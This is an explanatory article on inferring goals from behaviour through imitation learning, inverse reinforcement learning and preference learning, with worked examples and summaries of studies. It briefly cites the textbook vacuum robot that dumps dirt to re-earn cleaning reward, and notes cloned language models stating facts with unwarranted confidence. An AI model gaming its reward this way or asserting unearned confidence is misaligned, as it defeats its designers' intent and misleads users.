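# Inferring human goals and social preferences through preference learning and imitation learning

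## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Imitation learning and preference learning give an artificial intelligence system a goal without anyone having to write it down. In imitation learning, a computer records a person doing a task, while in preference learning, a person compares finished attempts and picks the better one. An algorithm then uses this record to train the system towards behaviour the person would want, sometimes by explicitly estimating the person's goal. Robots, route planners and chatbots use versions of these methods.

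Some tasks don't require inferring a goal from behaviour because they come with a score. Chess is scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that trained on that score by playing against themselves now beat the best human players. Most tasks have no such score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of two research traditions that infer preferences from choices, borrows an example from robotics, where there is no general theory for choosing a formula that would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving. A driver wants to keep up a good speed and also to stay well back from the car in front, but few drivers could say exactly how much of one they would give up for the other.

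If an engineer writes down only a rough version of the goal, the system often does something unintended. In a textbook example from Russell and Norvig, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

### The basic terms

The standard model of sequential choice is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states $s$ (the situations that can arise), actions $a$, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

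A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reward function* scores situations and actions, and it is the formal stand-in for a goal. Together they determine how good a policy is from a given starting point, namely the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

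Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that achieves high reward. When we infer a goal from behaviour, the reward function is unknown, and the evidence about it comes from a person in one of two forms. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them, such as an hour of steering and braking logged alongside camera footage. A *comparison* is a person's judgment that one outcome, behaviour or answer is better than another.

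Three routes lead from this evidence to a system that acts:

| Route | Input | Output | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | A policy | They do the task well enough to be worth copying |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Demonstrations, plus a model of how actions change the situation | A reward function | Their actions serve a goal, at least roughly |
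| Preference learning | Comparisons | A reward function, or directly a policy | Their judgments track what they want, at least roughly |

Imitation learning reproduces what a person does without inferring why they did it. This is an advantage in familiar surroundings, where copying the behaviour is enough and there is less to get wrong. Estimating the goal is more useful in unfamiliar surroundings, and economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues studied car taxes in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars and has rarely varied it. Danish buying habits under the high tax give little direct indication of what Danes would do under a low one, so the economists estimated what consumers wanted from cars, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. Similarly, copying its owner's actions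 gives a robot little guidance once somebody rearranges the kitchen, but it could make a new plan if it had a correct estimate of what the owner was trying to do.

### From an act back to a goal

Working backwards from an action to a goal takes a theory of how goals produce actions. The obvious one, that people always take the best option, is too brittle: a single slip of the hand would prove that the person wanted something else. *Boltzmann rationality* is the usual repair. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{its value})$:

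$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta U_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta U_k)}$$

Here $U_i$ is the value, or utility, of option $i$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. As $\beta$ grows they make fewer mistakes, and in the limit they make none. (Applied to comparisons between two options, the same formula is the Bradley–Terry model.)

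Suppose a person can either keep 10 coins or take 8 so that a stranger gets 6. Their utility is their own coins plus $\lambda$ times the stranger's coins, where $\lambda$ is their *altruism weight*. An observer considers two hypotheses equally likely, $\lambda = 0$ (selfish) and $\lambda = 0.5$ (a coin for the stranger is worth half a coin of one's own), and sets $\beta = 1$.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
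|---|---|---|
| Utility of keeping | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of sharing | 8 + 0 × 6 = 8 | 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 11 |
| Probability of sharing | e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.12 | e¹¹ / (e¹¹ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.73 |

The person shares. Bayes's rule weights each hypothesis by how probable it made that act:

$$P(\lambda = 0.5 \mid \text{shared}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.86$$

One act of sharing raises the observer's probability for the altruistic hypothesis from 50% to 86%. A second, independent act would raise it to 97%. If the person had kept the coins instead, the probability would have fallen from 50% to 23%.

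The answer depends heavily on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the person chooses almost at random, and one act of sharing gives a probability of only 54%. The answer also rests on the assumptions that one of the two hypotheses is true and that people err randomly, as the formula describes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), point out that people also hold false beliefs and plan badly, which produces systematic errors.

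Economists generally prefer a second interpretation of the randomness, in which the person may be choosing perfectly well based on things the observer can't see. Perhaps they are saving for a bus fare, or they know the stranger. If those hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the formula is exactly the same. So even when the formula fits someone's choices well, we can't tell from the fit alone whether they were making mistakes or knew more than the observer did.

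### Two meanings of "social preferences"

The altruism weight is one of two things that writers mean by "social preferences". It is part of a single person's utility function and can be positive, zero or negative. A spiteful person with $\lambda = -0.5$ would value sharing at 8 − 3 = 5, and would rather give up coins than see the stranger get them.

The other sense is the combined preferences of many people who disagree. Suppose 100 people must settle on one rule for dividing coins, and 60 want everyone to keep their own while 40 want sharing. Even perfect knowledge of all 100 utility functions doesn't determine what the group prefers. Somebody still has to decide whether to count everyone equally or give more weight to those who care most, and that decision is partly ethical.

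Learning how much each person cares about others is a separate problem from deciding how to combine different people's wishes. A hundred selfish people, all with altruism weights of zero, will still quarrel over who gets the coins. A system could also know every user's altruism weight exactly and still combine their wishes in a way most of them would call unfair.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

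Economists reached the inference problem first, though indirectly. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson hoped to rid the theory of consumer behaviour of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to replace axioms about unobservable preferences with axioms about what people buy on a given budget, which anyone can check. Later work stressed that the two sets of axioms are equivalent, and a theory meant to do without hidden preferences became a way to infer them from purchases.

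In the 1970s Daniel McFadden applied the probabilistic choice rule to survey and travel data, and in 1987 John Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions made over time. Rust studied one man, Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either did routine maintenance on the engine or paid a large one-off sum to replace it. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* describe the task as estimating the payoff function Zurcher was most likely maximising, and treat "inverse reinforcement learning" as another name for the same kind of model.

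That name comes from computer science. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000) worked the problem out for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified its central difficulty, that many different reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal, and called it degeneracy.

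Rawat and Rust describe the traditions in economics and computer science as independent in origin, but Russell already cited a paper by Rust, so the separation can't have been complete. The two fields have arrived at closely related equations, which economists mostly want to use to predict how people would respond to a policy that no government has tried, while computer scientists mostly want a machine that can do the task.

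### Do people reason this way about each other?

If people infer one another's preferences by inverting a model of how people choose, then IRL formalises something they already do. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports three experiments that tested this idea. Its model is the coin calculation with more options. An option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its items. The chooser follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ in effect equal to 1, and Bayes's rule turns the observed choice into an estimate of how much the chooser likes a particular item.

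In the first experiment, 85 undergraduates sorted 47 cards. Each card showed a person's choice among one to five bags of candy, and the students ordered the cards by how strongly the choice suggested a liking for candy X. Taking a bag that holds only X over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence of that liking. The evidence is much weaker when someone takes X along with three other candies over a bag holding just one, since nearly anyone would do that. About half the students sorted the same cards with electric shocks in place of candies, and judged tolerance for shock X.

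For candies, the model's ranking and the students' average ranking had a correlation of 0.98, with no parameters fitted to the students' answers. Both halves of Bayes's rule mattered. When Jern and colleagues tested a version that used only the probability that someone who liked X best would make the choice, the correlation was −0.51. That version fails on cards with a single bag because everyone is certain to take the only bag on offer, whether or not they like X best. A version that used only how surprising the choice was had a correlation of 0.74.

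The shock results are weaker. The model's correlation was 0.90, but a rival account did comparably well. It holds that observers use surface cues, such as how many items the chooser gave up, without any model of choosing. For candies, a regression could not beat the inverse model even with ten such cues, but for shocks two cues were enough, and a single cue gave a better fit for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis. Those regressions had the advantage of being fitted to the same rankings they were predicting. On cards held out from the fitting, a version designed to resist overfitting scored 0.88, close to the model's 0.90.

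The second experiment examined a puzzle from the psychologist Darren Newtson's 1974 work. Newtson had two rules of thumb for inferring from a choice that someone likes X. The evidence is stronger when the chosen option contains fewer other things, and when the chooser gives up more. Suppose Lee takes a bag with candies X and A and leaves two bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes X alone and leaves two bags of one. The first rule suggests that Rachel likes X more, the second suggests that Lee does, and Newtson had no way to weigh them. The inverse model slightly favours Rachel. If X is her favourite, it beats any other single candy, but a pair of other candies could outscore Lee's bag even if X is his favourite. The 20 online participants who saw this pair also leaned towards Rachel, and participants' average ratings matched the direction of the model's prediction in the other seven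 comparisons.

Experiment 3 bears most directly on Boltzmann rationality. If choosers always took the best option, watching someone make the same choice again would add no information. Thirty participants judged eight pairs of cases in which a perfect-maximiser model predicts a tie, and in all eight their average rating fell on the side the probabilistic model predicted. The participants expected other people to be somewhat unreliable, or to have reasons an observer can't see.

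This supports noisy choice in general more than it supports the exponential formula. When Jern and colleagues tried two other probabilistic rules, the candy correlations barely changed (0.97 and 0.96). The formula also has a known flaw, which they illustrate with an old puzzle about buses. A commuter chooses to drive rather than take a red bus. If a blue bus, identical except for its colour, is also available, the model counts it as another option the commuter rejected and so infers a stronger preference for the car.

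A larger gap is that these experiments measured what observers believe about choosers. Observers could expect Boltzmann-style choices from other people and be wrong. A close fit also doesn't reveal the mental steps involved. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper on what appear to be the same card-sorting data, Jern, Lucas and Kemp allow that the model might describe the problem people solve while simpler cues describe how they solve it. Still, the pattern isn't limited to adults sorting cards. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that a simple econometric model matched young children's inferences about what other people like.

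Copying someone and working out what they know often lead to the same action, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The brain-imaging study *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* describes an experiment that separated them. Participants watched two other agents play three slot machines whose food prizes were hidden. One agent had tastes similar to the participant's and the other did not, so copying was a decent strategy only with the first. Participants knew the agents' tastes and could use them to infer the prizes, whereas the usual problem is to infer the preferences themselves. This inference fitted the participants' behaviour better than copying did. They worked out from each agent's play what the machines were likely to dispense, then chose according to their own tastes.

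## How does imitation learning work, and when does copying fail?

Imitation learning relies on copying alone. Its simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network on a person's demonstrations to predict the action the person took in each situation, much as an image classifier learns to predict the label of each image.

### Cloning step by step

A computer first logs $N$ pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ of a situation and the action the person took in it. The network takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training then adjusts the network to lower its average loss on the log:

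$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Each pair of a situation and the person's action adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave that action a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. If the person turned left in 8 out of 10 situations that look identical to the network, the loss is lowest when the network turns left with probability 0.8. For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action instead. The procedure doesn't use a reward function.

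Dean Pomerleau used behavioral cloning in the late 1980s to train ALVINN, a neural network that drove a van. The project ran into a classic weakness of the method because competent drivers stay close to the middle of the road, so recordings of their driving have almost no examples of steering back from the edge. ALVINN would have needed those examples most when it had started to veer off course.

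### Why small errors compound

A driving policy's errors change what it sees next, whereas a network that sorts mail can misread one postcode without making the next envelope harder to read. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the person would not have done. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, the vehicle at some point ends up where the person never drove. The demonstrations don't cover those situations, so a second error is more likely than the first.

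The worst case is easy to calculate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step while the policy is still in familiar situations. Let $H$, the *horizon*, be the number of steps, and let each step be worth at most one point. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. If the policy never earns another point after an error, then an error at step $t$ costs $H - t + 1$ points, so

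$$\text{expected loss} \le \varepsilon\,[H + (H-1) + \dots + 1] = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a task of 100 steps loses up to about 5 points and a task of 200 steps up to about 20, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the maximum loss. This classical result on cloning comes from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's work in 2010. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical reassessment by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), Ross and Bagnell also showed that the quadratic growth actually occurs in some problems with only three states.

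### How DAgger gets its corrections

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It first lets an ordinary cloned policy act, errors included. For each situation the policy reaches, the person states what they would have done. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the van drifts towards the verge, the dataset gains an example of how to steer back.

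The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much loss a single error can cause. Let $\mu$ be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the person takes over immediately afterwards. The expected loss is then on the order of $\varepsilon\mu H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. If the person can always recover with a loss of 2 points, an error rate of 0.001 adds about 0.2 points of loss over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200, so the loss grows linearly. If the van can drive off a cliff, $\mu$ may be as large as $H$, and the growth is quadratic again.

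DAgger also needs a person available throughout training to say what to do in the situations a partly trained policy reaches. That is often expensive and sometimes impossible, and Foster and colleagues note that learning from a fixed set of recordings remains the dominant approach.

### When cloning beats the bounds, and when it doesn't

The quadratic calculation holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so that rate may fall. Foster and colleagues took this into account by analysing whole runs instead of single steps. They assumed that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and that one network (trained with the logarithmic loss above) handles every step. The chance that a run contains any error then depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies the network could represent,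 but not on the length of the run. Since one bad run can lose at most $H$ points, the expected loss grows linearly with $H$.

| Method | Growth of worst-case loss | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, classical analysis | $H^2$ | The network can represent the demonstrator's policy |
| DAgger | $\mu H$ | The same, and the person answers queries during training |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | $H$ | The network can represent the policy, one network serves all steps, and the demonstrator is consistent |
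| The same, with an inconsistent demonstrator | $H^2$ | As above, but the demonstrator's actions vary at random |

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the person can't improve on the linear result. They tested the theory on a simulated walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*. After they rescaled rewards to make tasks of different lengths comparable, the gap between the imitator and its demonstrator did not widen on longer tasks. However, the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which behave more consistently than people.

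A person's hand movement depends on the motion they have already begun as well as on where things are, so a policy that looks only at the current situation cannot represent it. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied how much this matters. They built simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted demonstrations that, like human ones, were smooth, varied in strategy, and included occasional mistakes and recoveries. The script could produce unlimited fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data could not explain a policy's failure. On both tasks in this experiment, a policy that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, while one that committed to 25 actions at a time, about half a second of movement, worked.

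Compounding error and unmodelled plans both seem to contribute to this result. Committing to 25 actions reduces compounding error by giving a policy fewer chances to go wrong. But Park and Levine also tested a policy that chose an action at every step, based on a snapshot up to nine steps old. It performed well, though not as well as the policy with 25-action chunks, so compounding error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also changed the script to form a new plan at every step, which removed the dependence on earlier movements. This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of policy but didn't close it.

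Their other results suggest that the loss poorly predicts how a cloned policy will behave. Performance kept improving after the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise, which is normally the sign to stop training. On one task, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same source. Multiplying the position inputs by 10 or by 0.1 changed the success rate substantially but barely changed the loss. Most of these comparisons used only two training runs per setting, and the demonstrations were imitations of human ones, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to human demonstrations. But other researchers had already reported several of these patterns with human data.

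### Causal confusion

Park and Levine also gave the policy a record of the last 24 steps. With this record, the policy predicted the demonstrations better but performed worse. One explanation they consider is *causal confusion*, in which an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the action but does not cause it. Human movement is smooth, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A policy that only repeats its previous action can therefore have a low loss and still be useless, because it continues whatever it is already doing.

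Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied the problem in 2019. Their best-known example is a car with a dashboard brake light that is visible in the training images. The light is on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can predict braking from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes how the imitator then waits for the light and ignores the other cars.

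In an experiment, De Haan and colleagues added an indicator of the player's previous action to images from Atari games. An imitator trained on these images could match the recorded actions well by repeating the indicated action, then fail when it had to play. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues reused the design with new recordings of people playing 15 games. Cloning scored worse with the indicator in all 15, even though the indicator took no information away from the network. The average score fell from 8,646 to 3,597 in *Q\*bert*, but only from 22.4 to 22.1 in *Freeway*.

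GABRIL is a method for telling the network where to look. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked the players' eyes over 1,160 minutes of play and turned each moment's gaze into a map of the screen, brightest where the person was looking. They then added a second term to the cloning loss that penalises the network when its internal activity is concentrated elsewhere. The network needs the gaze data only during training. Across the games with the indicator, this raised scores by an average of 27% over plain cloning, compared with 18% for the best rival used alone. On the unaltered games the gain was 13%, which one rival matched. In a driving simulator, with 200 demonstrations of 10 tasks, the driving score improved by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. (The headline figure of 179% in the paper compares one method's improvement over cloning with another's.)

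Gaze training only partly fixes the problem. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained imitator with the indicator on screen still scored below plain cloning without the indicator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for confusion over time, such as the policy that repeats its last action, since a gaze map shows which part of the screen matters but not which moment.

Such cues can appear without anyone planting them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with the sideways pull. The trained robot often pulled sideways when the background was white, knocking down the book on top. It succeeded 44% of the time. After a method called Cupid identified the demonstrations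 behind the failures and rebalanced the dataset, success rose to 84%. Reward models can similarly learn to rely on the wrong cue.

### When the person saw something the imitator cannot see

Removing a misleading cue doesn't help if the useful one is missing. Suppose a road is icy half the time. The driver can feel the ice through the steering wheel and brakes early when it is there and late when it isn't. The imitator has only a camera, and the icy road looks the same as the dry one. With unlimited data, cloning teaches it to brake early half the time, at random. This matches the driver's behavior as far as the camera can show, but the imitator brakes at the wrong time on half of its trips.

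Hidden information isn't always a problem. If the driver braked early or late depending on their mood, and both were equally safe, then random braking would give the same results as the driver's. What matters is whether the hidden factor affects both the person's action and the outcome. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a complete condition for when cloning can match the person's results, stated in terms of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a single decision the test works like this:

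1. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action.
2. Look for a set of variables $Z$ that the imitator can observe and that, once known, leaves the action and the outcome statistically independent.
3. If there is such a set, copying the person's choices given $Z$ reproduces their results.

Cloning loses this guarantee when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome and nothing the imitator observes can screen off that influence. The ice example has no suitable $Z$, while the mood example doesn't need one. The test uses only the shape of the diagram, and *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes that imitation can still succeed in some cases that fail it.

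Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested what happens when an imitator uses the wrong variables. A simulated four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze in unobserved wind. The demonstrator knows which way its body is facing, while the imitator instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the demonstrator's turns, partly because the wind affects both. After the demonstrations, the wind changes. A second set of mazes uses a humanoid body, with tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

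| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning with the misleading sensor | Cloning without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Ignoring the compass restores most of the ant's performance in the medium maze. It helps less as the runs get longer. Cloning reaches 89% of the demonstrator's success rate at about 300 steps, 71% at about 700 and 31% beyond 1,000. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to compounding error, though the longest runs also involved a more complicated body. Adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its runs from the demonstrator's, did worse on the longer tasks even without the misleading sensor. Two methods that combine the same choice of variables with ideas from inverse reinforcement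 learning did better, and one reached 58.9% in the large ant maze.

Testing can miss this fault, which is a more worrying problem for anyone who wants to use these systems. While the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, the algorithms that Tagor and colleagues tracked did about as well with the compass as without it, and sometimes better. The fault appeared only after the wind changed. Their own method avoids it, but requires a causal diagram that nobody has for most real tasks.

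A similar difficulty arises in medicine, where a doctor responds to how ill a patient is, but a computer gets noisy measurements whose errors differ between hospitals. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, show that cloning in this situation can be biased in a way that more demonstrations don't fix. Their intensive-care records included real vital signs but no treatment decisions, so they simulated a doctor who chose between three levels of treatment based on those signs and the patient's previous lactate level, a blood measure linked to severity. The imitator had only a noisy reading of the lactate. Cloning that used this reading became much less accurate when the measurement error changed, and cloning did worse with or without the reading when the mix of patients changed.

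Bo and Ghassami propose that the imitator instead learn the treatment the doctor would choose most often for given vital signs across the whole patient population. This approach was more robust to both kinds of change. But it cannot recover information the imitator doesn't see, so two patients with the same vital signs get the same treatment even if the doctor would have treated them differently.

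### Language models as imitators

Writing an answer is also a sequence of actions. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In *supervised fine-tuning*, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train a language model to predict those answers token by token. For an answer of $H$ tokens the loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

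Apart from the averaging, this is the cloning loss from the start of the section, so the weaknesses of cloning apply in principle. The model continues a person's text during training but its own text in use, so an early false statement can lead it into a kind of text that a careful writer wouldn't have produced. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Foster and colleagues ran simplified text-generation experiments and found that the imitator's performance depended little on length, although the results were messier than those for games and walking.

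Hidden information is probably the more serious concern. When a person looks up a date before answering a question, the training data includes the question and the confident answer but not the lookup. A model trained on many such answers can learn to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned the right ones.

### The case for copying and the case against it

Copying has a large advantage over optimising a score because nobody has to write the goal down, so there is no flawed formula to exploit, like the one that rewarded the vacuum robot for dumping its dirt. In familiar situations, a cloned policy does roughly what a person would do, and anyone can see what that is by looking at the demonstrations. Cloning also needs less compute and is more stable to train than reinforcement learning, since the system doesn't have to find good behaviour by trial and error.

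Behavioral cloning copies faults as readily as skills. The loss rewards the network for predicting a tired driver's late braking just as much as a good driver's early braking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore discarded every driving episode that had a collision and every game in which the player did worse than the best trained programs. This was sensible, but it meant they had a standard of good performance and applied it by choosing the data. Imitation learning avoids writing down a goal, but the choice of data often brings one back in.

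Copying many people can also produce a policy that none of them asked for. If the 100 people who disagreed about dividing coins each act on their own wishes, a policy cloned from all their choices will share at random 40% of the time, which matches the group's overall behavior because 40 of them wanted sharing.

The coin example also shows numerically how copying can fail in new situations, such as the rearranged kitchen. Suppose sharing still leaves the person with 8 coins, rather than the 10 they would have by keeping everything, but the stranger now gets only 1 coin, down from 6. A policy cloned from the first choice has no example of this new one and may well keep sharing. An observer who correctly estimated the person's altruism weight at 0.5 could calculate that sharing is now worth 8.5 to the person and keeping is worth 10. With $\beta = 1$, the person would share only about 18% of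 the time.

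## How is a goal recovered from demonstrations?

The observer of the coin choice had one act to explain and two hypotheses. IRL algorithms make the same backward inference, but from long records of behaviour and over an unlimited range of possible reward functions. Most of them use two nested loops. The outer loop picks a candidate reward function, and the inner loop computes how a person with that reward function would behave. The outer loop then adjusts the reward function to bring the predicted behaviour closer to the demonstrations, and the process repeats until they roughly match.

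A small example makes the methods easier to compare. A woman has three ways to walk home from work, and her phone logs which one she takes.

| Route | Minutes | Surface | Share of walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Dry | 60% |
| B | 6 | Muddy | 30% |
| C | 14 | Dry | 10% |

Suppose time and mud are the only things that matter to her. The task is to work out how much each of them matters.

### Assuming the person is optimal

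Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the assumption that the demonstrator always takes a best action. If rewards depend only on the situation, this means that the person's action in each situation must lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. For a person with policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V_\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

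Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition in a few lines from the definition of an optimal action. Values are a linear function of rewards. If $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, then $V_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$. Each inequality is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, so a standard linear program can search for rewards that satisfy all of them. When the whole policy is known, the method doesn't need an inner loop.

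Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies every inequality, since every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell added tie-breakers to rule it out. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and following the person's policy afterwards. The program looks for the reward that maximises

$$\sum_s \Big[ Q(s, \pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q(s,a) \Big] - c \sum_s |r(s)|$$

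with a cap on the size of any single reward. The first term favours rewards under which the person's action beats the runner-up by a wide margin. The second, with a penalty strength $c$ that the engineer picks, favours small and simple rewards. These are reasonable tastes in reward functions, but they don't come from evidence about the person. Lecture notes by Martin list two other problems: the method assumes an optimal expert, and in practice we usually see only some of the expert's behaviour rather than a complete policy. (Ng and Russell did include a third algorithm for that situation.)

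This approach fails for the walker because the only weights that make all three of her choices optimal are zero for minutes and zero for mud. Routes A and C are both dry, so they can both be optimal only if minutes don't matter to her. Route B can then tie with them only if mud doesn't matter either.

### Matching what the person gets

Abbeel and Ng found that an imitator can sometimes do as well as the person without learning the person's reward. They describe each situation by a list of *features* $\phi(s)$, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. A policy's *feature counts* are the discounted totals it accumulates on average:

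$$F(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The value of a policy is then $w \cdot F(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature counts earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1, policies whose counts differ by at most $\varepsilon$ earn rewards that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The walker averages 9.2 minutes and goes through mud on 30% of her walks. Anyone who matches those two numbers does as well as she does by her own standards, even without knowing how much she dislikes mud.

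The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the person's feature counts from the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Add that policy's feature counts to the list and go back to step 2.

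Steps 2 and 3 are the outer loop, and step 4 is the inner one. The algorithm produces a set of policies. An engineer can pick one by looking at how they behave, or the system can draw one at random at the start of each run, using probabilities chosen to bring the average feature counts close to the person's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations this requires depends on the number of features and not on the number of situations. The guarantee is still very conservative. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence of success. Their driving experiment used 15 features and a single two-minute demonstration per driving style, and the results looked successful when judged by eye.

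In that experiment, one of them drove on a simulated highway in five styles, some of them deliberately dreadful. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and they chose a policy by inspection. Four of the styles show what it learned about collisions:

| Style | Time in collision, person | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
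| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane nasty: leave the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collisions, but one was aiming at the other cars and the other didn't care about them. The inferred weight on collisions is clearly positive for the first driver and almost zero for the second. An inferred reward can therefore add information about goals to a description of behaviour. Abbeel and Ng caution, however, that their theory makes guarantees only about performance, not about the weights.

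Feature matching has a problem when the demonstrator is inconsistent. The only mixture of the three routes that averages 9.2 minutes and 30% mud is the walker's mixture of 60%, 30% and 10%. Step 4 produces only policies that are optimal for some set of weights, and route C is the single best route only for someone who enjoys extra minutes. To imitate the walker, the algorithm therefore has to treat her as someone who likes long walks on one day in ten. It seems more natural to say that she has one set of tastes and doesn't always follow them exactly.

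### Allowing for mistakes

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives the person one reward function and lets them err. It applies the reasoning of the coin example to a whole sequence of actions. Given a prior probability $P(r)$ for each possible reward function and a set of demonstrations $D$,

$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a'))}$$

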